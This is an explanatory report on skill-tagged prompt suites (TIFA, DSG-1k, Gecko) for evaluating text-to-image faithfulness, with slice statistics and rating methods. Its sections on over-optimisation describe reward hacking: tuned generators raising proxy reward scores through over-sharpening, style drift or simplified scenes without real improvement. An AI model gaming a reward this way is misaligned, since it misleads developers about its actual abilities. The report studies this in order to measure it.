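# Skill-tagged prompt suites for human evaluation of text-to-image faithfulness: TIFA, DSG-1k and Gecko

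## What it means to test a tuned image generator skill by skill

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. A skill-tagged prompt suite is a fixed set of prompts, each labelled with the skills it tests, such as counting, colour, object position or legible writing, and a method for rating whether an image shows what its prompt describes. The three best-known suites are TIFA, DSG-1k and Gecko. Researchers built them to compare different generators, but developers can also use them to compare one generator before and after reward tuning, a further stage of training, to see which skills it improved and which it damaged.

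### Reward tuning and over-optimisation

An image generator first learns from many captioned images. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes training Google's Imagen on about 860 million image-text pairs. Reward tuning then starts from the trained generator, called the base model. The generator draws images for many prompts, a scoring program called the reward gives each image a number, and training shifts the generator towards images that score well.

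Some rewards check fixed facts. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) calls tuning on these rewards a common last step in training and cites Flow-GRPO, a tuning method that raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and the same detector had supplied the reward. Other rewards are trained models. For *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video generators, the developers trained a vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text) to score images, then tuned the generator on its scores. They assembled the reward's training data with a heuristic instead of the usual human annotation.

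In either case the reward replaces human ratings, because tuning needs scores for far more images than anyone could pay people to rate. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with text tasks where a program can verify the answer. Image rewards are mostly imperfect proxies for human judgement, and tuning pushes the generator towards images that score highly, even when those scores are wrong.

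Over-optimisation is training on a reward past the point where a higher score means a better image to people. Many papers on image generators call it reward hacking. Measuring it began with work on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Its experiments replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained on a second, imperfect reward fitted to the gold model's outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The gold score first rises like √K, where K is the distance (the KL divergence) between the outputs of the tuned model and those of the base model. Beyond some value of K the gold score falls, even as further tuning raises the training reward. Their own analysis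 ties the safe value of K to the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to build the reward, so doubling the safe distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Over-tuned generators often produce visible faults. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as typical signs, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows a generator that, late in tuning, added people to images without cause and drifted towards an animated style. Tuning does not always cause such faults. In a blind comparison for *Z-Reward* (2026), people judged images from before and after tuning, on prompts held out from training, and their verdicts agreed with the gains in reward.

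### Faithfulness, image quality and preference

A "better" image could be one that looks better or one that matches the prompt more closely. For example, given "A black apple and a green backpack", a prompt from one of the early suites, the generator might return a crisp, beautifully lit photograph of a green apple beside a black backpack.

The image's quality, meaning how good it looks apart from the prompt, is excellent. Its faithfulness, meaning how well it shows what the prompt says, is middling. Both objects are there but both colours are wrong, so a rater who checks those four facts would pass two. Overall preference is which image a person would rather have, which depends on the person and the alternative. If the alternative were a smeared picture with the right colours, someone decorating a wall might well choose this image, but someone illustrating a catalogue would not.

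The three also diverge in practice. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared images from its generator, Parti, with real images retrieved for the same captions. Annotators judged the same pairs on realism and on match to the text. They chose the real images as more realistic, by 54.8% to 45.2%, but Parti's as the better match, by 55.2% to 44.8%.

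Careful studies therefore have people judge faithfulness separately from other qualities. In the tests for *Imagen 3* (2024), raters chose which image they would rather see if they were using the tool. In another task, they chose which image better captured the intent of the prompt, regardless of its flaws or appeal. Annotators for *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) gave each image four scores, for plausibility, alignment with the text, aesthetics and overall quality.

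Preference rewards tend to combine these things into one score. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023), an early example, answered an overall question covering match to the text, visual fidelity and harmlessness, though they also answered a separate question about the match alone. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes another preference reward whose annotators put image quality ahead of alignment when the two conflicted. A generator tuned on such a reward can raise its score even if the apple is still green. Hong and colleagues saw something like this when they tuned the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. A preference reward raised its aesthetic scores and lowered its scores for composing the right objects in the right arrangement, while rewards for matching the prompt did roughly the reverse. Those scores came from automatic metrics, so the result is stronger evidence that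 rewards and metrics diverge than of what people would have seen.

### Skills, tags and slices

Even a pure measure of faithfulness can mislead if it is reported as one number. An average over a whole suite weights each skill by how many prompts or questions test it. If tuning improves a skill that many prompts test and damages one that few prompts test, the average goes up despite the damage. In TIFA, questions about objects outnumber questions about shape by more than a hundred to one, so a generator could stop rendering shapes correctly and its overall score would barely change.

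Gains can be just as uneven, and an overall figure can hide this. Bhatnagar tested the Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion on 398 new prompts, a fifth of which specified a position, such as one object left of another. For those prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the tuned model was correct 92% of the time. For the other four fifths, a person found a correct image among three from the base model about as often as a single image from the tuned model was correct.

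*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill as a challenge in generation, such as rendering text, and a sub-skill as a narrower challenge within it, such as rendering long or nonsense text. A tag is a label that assigns a prompt, a word or a question to a skill. A slice is all the prompts or questions that share a tag. The slice change, the main quantity in this report, is the tuned model's mean score on a slice minus the base model's mean score on the same prompts.

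The scores often come from question-based rating. Usually a language model turns the prompt into short questions with known answers, such as "Is there an apple?" and "Is it black?" A person or a visual question answering (VQA) model then answers them from the image alone. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines faithfulness as the share of questions answered correctly. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out that, unlike a single similarity score, the individual answers also show where the fault lies, which in the apple picture would be the colour.

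When people do the rating, it matters whether they agree with one another. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Wiles and colleagues found values from 0.36 to 0.82 across four generators, two prompt sets and three ways of rating single images. At 0.36, the raters still disagreed almost two thirds as much as random ratings would. A high alpha shows only that raters are consistent, which they can be even if they all misread the same blurred sign.

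### From a slice change to a claim about a skill

Suppose a developer tunes a generator, runs a suite on both versions and finds that the tuned version scores higher on the counting slice. The conclusion that tuning improved counting depends on four premises.

1. The prompts or questions in the slice test the skill they are labelled with. This fails if success on them depends mainly on something else, for instance on whether the generator can draw some rare object at all.
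2. The ratings measure success at that skill. This fails if the raters or the VQA model respond to something else in the image, such as its polish, or misread what is there.
3. The measured change is larger than noise. This fails if a fresh draw of images, prompts or raters could easily produce a difference of that size between two equally able models.
4. The change comes from that skill and not from something else that moved with it. This fails if, say, apples that used to be missing now appear, so that the question about their colour can at last come out right although the generator handles colour no better than before.

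Conclusion: tuning improved the skill (or, if the score fell, damaged it).

The comparison uses the same generator before and after tuning, on the same prompts and ideally from the same starting noise, so there is little doubt that tuning caused any real change that shows up in the scores. It is less clear what to call that change. More images and more raters help with premise 3 but do very little for the other premises.

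Premise 2 needs more care when measuring a change than when measuring a single score. A judge may still get the difference between two versions about right if it errs equally often on both, but not if its errors favour one of them, which tuning can cause. Bhatnagar compared one image from the tuned model with the best of 16 from the base model, chosen by a vision-language model. Human raters gave the tuned model a 5.5-point advantage. A detector-based judge of the same kind as the training reward measured about twice that, because it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. A vision-language judge measured no advantage.

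Premise 4 is perhaps the easiest to forget, since a change in score is easily mistaken for a change in skill. Hong and colleagues noticed that generators tuned on rewards for matching the prompt began to produce simpler scenes centred on the objects. If such a generator's counting scores rise, it may have learned to count, or only to leave out the clutter that used to spoil the count. The difference matters to a user who wants four dogs in a busy street, because a generator that has only learned to simplify may leave out the busy street or still draw the wrong number of dogs.

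### From DrawBench to Gecko

Testing by category is older than most reward tuning of image generators. Saharia and colleagues released DrawBench, a suite of 200 prompts in 11 categories, with Imagen in May 2022. For each prompt, raters compared eight images from each of two models and chose which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption. Each category had 25 raters. They clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for quality in all 11 categories, but for match to the caption in only seven. Some categories are skills, such as counting and colours. Others, such as "Reddit", are only sources of prompts, so a loss there would be hard to interpret. DrawBench is still in use. For *EPIC* (2026), a method for steering generators, participants judged visual quality and prompt alignment separately on DrawBench.

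PartiPrompts followed a month later, with 1,600 prompts and two labels for each, one of 12 categories of content and one of 11 kinds of challenge. Five annotators judged each pair of images. Yu and colleagues broke down the votes by category and found that a large version of Parti matched the text better than a small one in most categories, but the two tied on produce and plants. Many of the prompts could fit several labels, and the team chose a single primary one by hand. "A team playing baseball at the beach" went under people and not outdoor scenes, because people always took priority. "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" has quantity as its challenge, which is already a difficulty for premise 1, because a generator could draw seven dogs and still fail on which way they face.

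Side-by-side votes show which of two models wins a category, but not how often either one succeeds, so a poor model can win clearly against a worse one. Later suites made it possible to score each image on its own. TIFA, in 2023, attached a category to every question about an image. DSG-1k, later that year, split the questions into single facts and specified which had to be asked first. Gecko, released in 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, added prompts written to test named skills and collected human ratings of the same images in four ways. Each suite also reused earlier prompts. TIFA took most of those in DrawBench and PartiPrompts, DSG-1k took 160 from TIFA, and half of Gecko's come from the datasets behind DSG-1k.

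## TIFA: a category for every question

In TIFA, Hu and colleagues label each question with a category, whereas DrawBench and PartiPrompts label whole prompts. A prompt about a wet dog on a beach produces questions about an animal, a place, an action and a position, and each answer counts towards the score for its own category. One bad image can therefore lower the scores for several categories.

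### From a prompt to a score

Hu and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". Using 15 examples that the researchers annotated by hand as a guide, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, first extracts the prompt's elements (noun phrases, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and other phrases of up to three words). In the same pass, it assigns each element to a category and writes two questions about it. One should get a "yes" if the image is faithful, and the other is a multiple-choice question with the element itself as the answer.

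| Element | Category | Yes/no question | Question with the element as its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal/human | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? |
| wet | attribute | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? |
| standing | activity | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? |
| beach | location | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? |
| ocean | location | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? |
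| next to | spatial | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? |

The other seven categories are object, food, counting, colour, material, shape and "other", which mostly covers ideas from abstract art, such as "steampunk". No category covers legible writing, so a developer can't use the category scores to check whether tuning has made a model worse at it.

A second language model, UnifiedQA, then filters the questions. It is given the prompt but no image, and answers each question twice, once with the choices and once freely. A question is kept if the multiple-choice answer matches GPT-3's and the free answer shares enough words with it (a word-level F1 score above 0.7). In the table, "What type of place is this?" appears twice, once with "beach" as the expected answer and once with "ocean". UnifiedQA will give the same free answer both times, and it cannot match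 both expected answers, so the filter removes at least one copy.

When people checked 1,000 of the surviving questions, they found only seven unreasonable, but Hu and colleagues report no such check of the categories, on which premise 1 depends. Even some of the hand-annotated categories are debatable. For a prompt about several cows, one example puts "several" under counting, with the question "are there several cows?" A generator can pass that question without being able to draw a specific number of cows. The filter also lets through some questions that overlap or cover two facts at once, a problem Cho and colleagues later set out to fix with DSG-1k.

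Finally a VQA model answers the surviving questions from the image. For a prompt T, an image I and N questions, the score is:

faithfulness(T, I) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[answerᵢ = expected answerᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues' conference poster shows a nearly identical prompt about a black dog, with six yes/no questions. The image fails only "Is the dog standing?", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. A suite's score is the average over its images, and a category's score is the share of its questions that the VQA model answered correctly.

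The formula treats each question independently. If the generator leaves out the dog, an accurate answerer will say "no" to four of the six yes/no questions in the table, with one failure in each of four slices: animal/human, attribute, activity and spatial. If tuning then only restores the dog, scores in all four slices can rise together, so premise 4 may fail for any prompt whose attributes and relations depend on an object.

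### The benchmark and its uneven slices

TIFA v1.0, the fixed suite, has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. About half the prompts (2,000) are captions of real photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection. The rest, which Hu and colleagues call free-form text, come from PartiPrompts (1,420), DrawBench (161) and PaintSkill (500), the last of which is an earlier set for testing generators. The team left out PartiPrompts' abstract prompts and DrawBench's misspellings and rare words. The prompts average 10.5 words, 4.3 elements and 6.3 questions, which means many elements have one question instead of two.

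Nobody balanced the categories, so objects have 7,854 questions, while counting has 986, material 209 and shape 69. This is roughly what one would expect from captions, since people describing a photograph name the things in it and seldom mention their shape.

Two thirds of the questions (17,226) are yes/no questions designed to have "yes" as the correct answer. A VQA model that always answered "yes" would get nearly all of these right without using the image, so scores in the sixties or seventies are less impressive than they seem.

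A comparison of a model before and after tuning should use the question file that Hu and colleagues published, because generating new questions for the tuned model would change the test as well as the model. OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that wrote the published questions, and the replacement code uses a different model with fewer examples, so it produces slightly different questions.

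Researchers still use the TIFA score, though often without the categories. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports only the overall figure. *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (2026) keeps the formula but breaks scores down by type of scenario and by the number of objects in the prompt. Hu and colleagues had earlier found that scores for every generator fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals, people or foods. Scores for real COCO photographs stayed level, which rules out the explanation that the VQA model struggles with crowded pictures.

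### Rating whole images and answering single questions

TIFA is an automatic method, but Hu and colleagues checked it in two studies that used the same 20 graduate students as raters.

In one study, the students rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Five generators each drew an image for 160 prompts, a set now known as TIFA160, and two students rated each of the 800 images. They saw the five images for a prompt together, and the instructions told them to ignore image quality and count elements:

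- 5 if the image matches the prompt perfectly
- 4 if at most two elements, and at most a third of them, are missing or wrong
- 3 if it is worse than that, but no more than half are missing or wrong
- 2 if more than half are missing or wrong
- 1 if none of the major objects is right

An element that raters could not recognise counted as missing, and a partly correct one, such as a hat that was not clearly a train conductor's hat, counted as half missing. If an object was missing, its attributes, activities and relations also counted as missing, a rule that the automatic score lacks. For example, the wet-dog prompt has six elements. An image of a dry dog standing in the right place is missing one of them and scores 4, while an image of an empty beach is missing four (the dog, "wet", "standing" and "next to") and scores 2.

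Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was 0.67. Hu and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, which is also the term used for values from 0.6 to 0.8 in *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a guide to a statistics package. Krippendorff's own standard is stricter. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as treating 0.8 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, a minimum these ratings only just meet.

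The paper used the ratings to evaluate automatic metrics. TIFA scores with mPLUG, the recommended VQA model, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, against 0.33 for CLIPScore, which reduces the match between text and image to a single similarity number. TIFA was therefore clearly better at ranking whole images. The comparison doesn't show whether its scores for individual categories are reliable, because each rating from 1 to 5 applies to a whole image. A metric could correlate just as well overall even if its shape questions measured nothing useful. The set is also small by later standards, with 1,600 ratings against the roughly 108,000 that Wiles and colleagues collected for Gecko.

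In the other study, the students answered 1,029 of the multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 126 of the same images, as the VQA model had. Two students answered each question and a third broke ties. Unlike the model, they could choose "None of the above" when no option fitted. Alpha was 0.88. These answers do have categories, so they could in principle show whether people and the VQA model agree on each skill. But if the questions followed the proportions of the full suite, only about 39 concerned counting and about three shape.

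The figures 0.67 and 0.88 don't prove that people agree more when they answer single questions, but there is a good reason why they might. Someone rating the wet-dog image as a whole has to list its elements, decide whether a damp-looking dog is wet, remember what follows if the dog is missing, and convert the count into a score. Two careful people can differ at any of these steps, whereas a single question such as "Is the dog standing?" leaves them far less room to disagree.

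The two figures are still a poor test of this idea. The studies covered different numbers of images, and the question study had a rule for doubtful cases (if it is unclear whether a person is a man, answer "no") that would produce agreement whether or not the students saw the same thing. Alpha also depends on how heavily each mismatch counts. A 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1 on a scale, while all mismatches between unordered answers count equally. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which the same ratings produce an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers. The difference between the lowest and highest of these values is half the gap between the TIFA studies, and Hu and colleagues do not state which version they used. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator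 Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, warn that the acceptable alpha value varies greatly between tasks for this reason.

Better comparisons exist for text. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), raters judged how faithful the same 120 summaries were to their source documents, both as wholes and clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, the average spread between raters was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 when the researchers averaged the clause judgements. Part of the improvement probably comes from the averaging, which lets separate mistakes cancel out.

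Finer judgements do not always improve agreement, though. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, asked physicians to rate answers to patients' questions either whole or one sentence at a time. Rating by sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement), but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A sentence can mostly be judged correct or incorrect on its own, but relevance depends on the whole answer. If the same holds for images, single questions should help most with details such as a dog's colour or the number of apples, and least with properties of the whole picture, such as art style.

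### Three versions of Stable Diffusion, category by category

Hu and colleagues used the slices to compare three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The versions differ in the length and data of their training, so this is not a test of reward tuning, but the arithmetic is the same as for a slice change. These were the percentages of correct answers in 2023:

| Category | Questions | v1.1 | v1.5 | v2.1 | Change, v1.1 to v2.1 |
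|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 7,854 | 75.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | +7.3 |
| animal/human | 3,501 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.2 | +7.0 |
| attribute | 3,399 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.8 | +4.2 |
| activity | 2,851 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 82.0 | +8.2 |
| spatial | 2,265 | 69.4 | 72.9 | 76.1 | +6.7 |
| location | 1,840 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 82.8 | +4.4 |
| colour | 1,743 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 83.6 | +7.9 |
| counting | 986 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | +7.3 |
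| food | 911 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 | +2.5 |
| material | 209 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 88.5 | +8.1 |
| other | 201 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 | +3.4 |
| shape | 69 | 66.7 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

The overall score rose from 75.7 to 82.0, and nearly every category improved, though shape ended at the score where it started. Counting barely changed between the first two versions and then gained almost seven points, a pattern not visible in the overall score.

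Hu and colleagues also scored the COCO captions and the free-form prompts separately. Scores for shape did not improve steadily on either set. Scores for food and "other" departed from the upward trend only on the free-form prompts, though both improved in the combined figures above. So a category score, like an overall score, can hide a setback if it mixes familiar requests with strange ones.

The spatial results are a reason for caution. AttnGAN, a 2017 generator, scored 70.8 on spatial questions, slightly above Stable Diffusion 1.1, despite scoring only 58.1 overall and 41.9 on counting. AttnGAN could often barely draw objects, so it is hard to believe that it was better at arranging them. More likely, the VQA model could answer many of these questions correctly by saying "yes" or by picking the usual arrangement, such as motorcyclists being outside a building rather than inside. If so,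 part of the spatial score did not depend on the image, and premises 1 and 2 are both in doubt for spatial questions.

### What 69 questions can support

The three shape scores correspond to 46, 45 and 46 correct answers out of 69. The whole dip and recovery is one question.

A share p of correct answers to n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this error with every such score. For 46 out of 69, it is 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side. If two versions are treated as separate samples, the interval for the difference between them is about 16 points either side. The shape result is therefore consistent with a true gain of 6.3 points, the same as the overall gain, and with a loss of that size. The shape scores did not improve, but they give almost no reason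 to think that shape lagged behind the other skills.

The suite's many other questions do not make the shape score more precise. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that each sub-task needs its own error bars. They also show that the usual interval is too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 55% to 77% for the shape score.

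The 69 questions are also not fully independent. Two questions about the same triangular block will usually both pass or both fail, so in the worst case the slice is equivalent to only about 35 independent questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one language benchmark.

Comparing both versions on the same questions helps, because only the questions whose answers changed then matter. Even if every change is from wrong to right, it takes at least six, or 8.7 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold. Five changed answers would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. If any answers changed from right to wrong, more than six improvements are needed.

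Results for the larger categories are clearer. Counting rose by 7.3 points with a margin of about 4, or just under 6 if every question had a redundant duplicate, so that gain looks real. The 2.5-point rise in food has a margin of 3.6 and could be noise. To measure a change in shape to within five points without pairing, a developer would need about 680 independent shape questions, ten times as many as TIFA v1.0 contains. Hu and colleagues suggested that users build their own versions devoted to a single category, which is the only way to get an answer for shape.

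## DSG-1k: single-fact questions and the order in which they are asked

Some of TIFA's questions cover two facts, some repeat each other, and a single missing object can make an image fail several of them. Later in 2023, Cho and colleagues, including TIFA's lead author, published the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), a method for writing better questions, and DSG-1k, a suite built with it. The method removes most of the two-fact and repeated questions. A missing object still makes an image fail several questions, but the answers about that object no longer contradict each other.

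### From a sentence to a graph of questions

The name comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in the 1960s analysed the meaning of a sentence by breaking it into simpler statements. Cho and colleagues break prompts down in the same way until they reach atomic propositions. Each atomic proposition is true or false of a given image and cannot be split into smaller statements of the same kind.

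These propositions fall into four types. An entity is a thing or part of a thing, such as a chair or the back of a chair. An attribute is a property of an entity, such as its colour, its material, how many there are or any words written on it. A relation links two entities, as in "next to" or "kicks". A global feature, such as bright lighting, belongs to the whole image.

A language model first lists the propositions as tuples (short lists in brackets), then rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question, and finally records which tuples depend on which others. Separate steps worked better than asking for everything at once, because each step had room for more than 20 worked examples instead of fewer than ten. PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the published questions.

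One of the paper's own example prompts is "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors". Worked by hand, it gives six questions:

| No. | Tuple | Type | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (motorcycle) | entity | Is there a motorcycle? | none |
| 2 | (doors) | entity | Are there doors? | none |
| 3 | (motorcycle, blue) | attribute: colour | Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 |
| 4 | (motorcycle, parked) | attribute: state | Is the motorcycle parked? | 1 |
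| 5 | (doors, paint chipped) | attribute: state | Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 2 |
| 6 | (next to, motorcycle, doors) | relation: spatial | Is the motorcycle next to the doors? | 1 and 2 |

In a diagram, arrows would run from question 1 to questions 3, 4 and 6, and from question 2 to questions 5 and 6. The question at the start of an arrow is the parent, and the question at the end is its child. A child question makes sense only if the answer to all its parents is "yes". For example, asking whether the motorcycle is blue makes no sense if the image has no motorcycle.

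Some later versions simplify this structure. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026) applies DSG questions to video and has a model write the whole set in one go, as a tree of at most 20 questions. Each question in a tree has only one parent, so question 6 could depend on the motorcycle or on the doors, but not on both.

The correct answer to every DSG question is "yes", so a VQA model's bias towards "yes" matters even more than in TIFA. A model that always answered "yes" would give every image a score of 100%, and recording the dependencies wouldn't help, because the model would also answer "yes" to the parent questions.

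### When the motorcycle is missing

Suppose the generator draws two battered blue doors and no motorcycle. A careful person would answer "yes" only to questions 2 and 5, for a score of 2/6, or 0.33. A VQA model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether there is a motorcycle, then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. Cho and colleagues collected several such mistakes. For the prompt "A car playing soccer, digital art", one model answered that there was no car, and then that the car was playing soccer.

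If the VQA model makes this mistake on all three children of the motorcycle question, the score depends heavily on how the developer treats them:

| Treatment of children whose parent failed | "Yes" answers counted | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the answers as given | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| count them as "no" | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| leave them out | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The standard DSG rule counts a child question as "no" if its parent question fails. The paper describes these child questions as skipped, but the code that Cho, Hu and colleagues released sends every question to the VQA model, then sets the score of any child with a failed parent to zero. A relation scores zero if either of its two entities is missing.

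The rule makes the VQA model's score agree with the careful person's, but one missing motorcycle still lowers the scores of three slices (entity, attribute and relation), much as the missing dog did in TIFA. Excluding the child questions would avoid this, but the colour slice would then contain different questions for the base model and the tuned model, which complicates a before-and-after comparison.

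Cho and colleagues tried all three treatments and found that the choice made almost no difference to how well scores tracked people's 1-to-5 ratings of whole images. With PaLI, a Google VQA model, the rank correlation was 0.571 with the standard rule (children of a failed question count as "no"), 0.561 with those children left out, and 0.570 with dependencies ignored. The choice mattered more for single questions. PaLI's answers matched people's on 73.8% of questions with the standard rule, 71.4% with the children left out, and 65.2% with dependencies ignored.

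The paper takes the second result as a sign that people allow for dependencies implicitly. That may be true, but the raters were also instructed to mark a question invalid if it made no sense for the image, with a missing motorbike as the example. Some of the better match probably comes from giving the people and the program similar rules.

Later papers don't all follow the standard rule, so comparing their "DSG scores" is risky. *CRAFT* (2025) defines the DSG score as the share of "yes" answers among questions whose parents succeeded. The picture of the two doors would score 0.67 under that definition and 0.33 under the original rule.

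*Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the children of failed questions. Counting them as failures instead kept the ranking of the 13 generators nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.978), with changes in two positions. One likely reason is that recent generators seldom omit entities. They scored about 90% to 97.5% on entities for English prompts, so few questions had a failed parent. The rule should matter more for weak generators. Cho and colleagues saw more contradictory answers for the weaker models they tested, which more often failed to draw the object.

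### Four requirements and a check on 30 prompts

Cho and colleagues set four requirements for the questions about a prompt:

- **Atomic.** Each question covers one fact. If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is "no", the fault could be the colour or the whole motorcycle.
- **Complete, without invention.** The questions cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
- **Unique.** No two questions ask the same thing, since a repeated fact would count twice in the score.
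- **Valid dependencies.** Each child really does need its parent to be true.

To test the generated questions, experts judged them for 30 prompts from TIFA160 and wrote tuples for the same prompts by hand. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then made most of the same kinds of judgement for all 160 prompts.

| Measure | DSG, experts, 30 prompts | TIFA, experts, 30 prompts | DSG, GPT-3.5, 160 prompts | TIFA, GPT-3.5, 160 prompts |
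|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions that cover one fact | 96.5% | 78.5% | – | – |
| hand-written tuples covered by a question | 100% | – | 96.0% | – |
| questions that match a hand-written tuple | 92.2% | – | 98.3% | – |
| unique questions | 97.5% | 65.4% | 90.5% | 73.4% |
| valid parent-child pairs | 100% | – | 99% | – |

The experts counted only three of TIFA's five questions for "A chair in the corner on a boat" as unique. "Is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" cover the same fact, and "is there a chair in the corner?" and "is the chair in the corner?" cover nearly the same one.

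Three experts (or two, according to the paper's description of the atomicity test) judged a very small sample of 30 prompts. The suite averages just under eight questions per prompt, so they would have seen about 230 DSG questions, perhaps five of them about counting. The gaps of 18 and 32 points between DSG and TIFA are still too large to attribute to chance. Despite the perfect score for dependencies on these 30 prompts, the true error rate could be as high as about one prompt in ten.

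The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation than their number. All 30 came from TIFA160, whose prompts are mostly short and tidy, while the other 900 in DSG-1k include whole paragraphs and long strings of style words. The worked examples given to the language model also came from the experts' annotations of TIFA160, so the method was probably tested on the same kind of prompt as its examples.

GPT-3.5 covered more prompts but judged them less well. It treated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates, apparently because both mention the ostrich's position. For dependencies, it checked only whether the thing named in the parent question also appeared in the child question. It did not assess atomicity, because language models of the time could not do so reliably.

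Most of the mismatches the experts found were questions about things they had not written down themselves. Some were harmless, such as separate questions about the front and back wheels. Others could not be answered from the image. For "A group of giraffes are gathered together in their enclosure", the model generated a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes. Cho and colleagues accept that a good method should leave such questions out, but DSG has no step to remove them.

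A set of questions can also cover every word of a prompt and still miss its meaning. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) used DSG to write questions about fractions and broken objects, and had five people answer each one. Agreement was high overall (alpha = 0.903). But one prompt asked for a pencil with one half red and the other half blue, and two of its questions were "Is there half of a pencil?" and "Is the pencil in two halves?" For one image, all five said that one half was red and the other blue, but answered "no" to both of those questions. The image seems to match the prompt exactly, yet it passes only three of the five questions. If the colour questions had been children of "Is there half of a pencil?", the standard rule would have cut the score to one out of five.

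Short, atomic questions can be ambiguous too. The same five raters saw an image for a prompt about one plate broken into two pieces. All five agreed that there was a plate, but when asked "Is there one plate?", three said no and two said yes. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a broken plate counts as one.

As with TIFA, none of these checks tested whether the questions have the right categories.

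### Prompts from ten datasets

DSG-1k has 1,060 prompts, made up of the 160 in TIFA160 and 100 from each of nine other datasets. Cho and colleagues group them by origin into eight slices:

| Source slice | Datasets | Prompts | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA160 | TIFA | 160 | mixed, such as "A Christmas tree with lights and teddy bear" |
| Paragraph | Stanford Paragraphs, Localized Narratives | 200 | descriptions several sentences long |
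| Relation | VRD | 100 | lists of bare facts, such as "chair next to table. shirt on person" |
| Counting | CountBench | 100 | captions that include a number of objects |
| Real users | DiffusionDB, Midjourney-prompts | 200 | prompts that people typed into generators |
| Poses | PoseScript | 100 | body positions, described limb by limb |
| Commonsense-defying | Whoops | 100 | odd scenes, such as "A man riding a jet ski through the desert" |
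| Text | DrawText-Creative | 100 | images that should contain particular words |

These prompts produce 8,258 questions: 3,398 about entities, 2,251 about attributes, 2,082 about relations and 527 about global features. Unlike TIFA, the suite includes a category for legible writing, which has 110 questions. Other finer categories are also small, including counting (190), material (98), shape (88) and texture (79).

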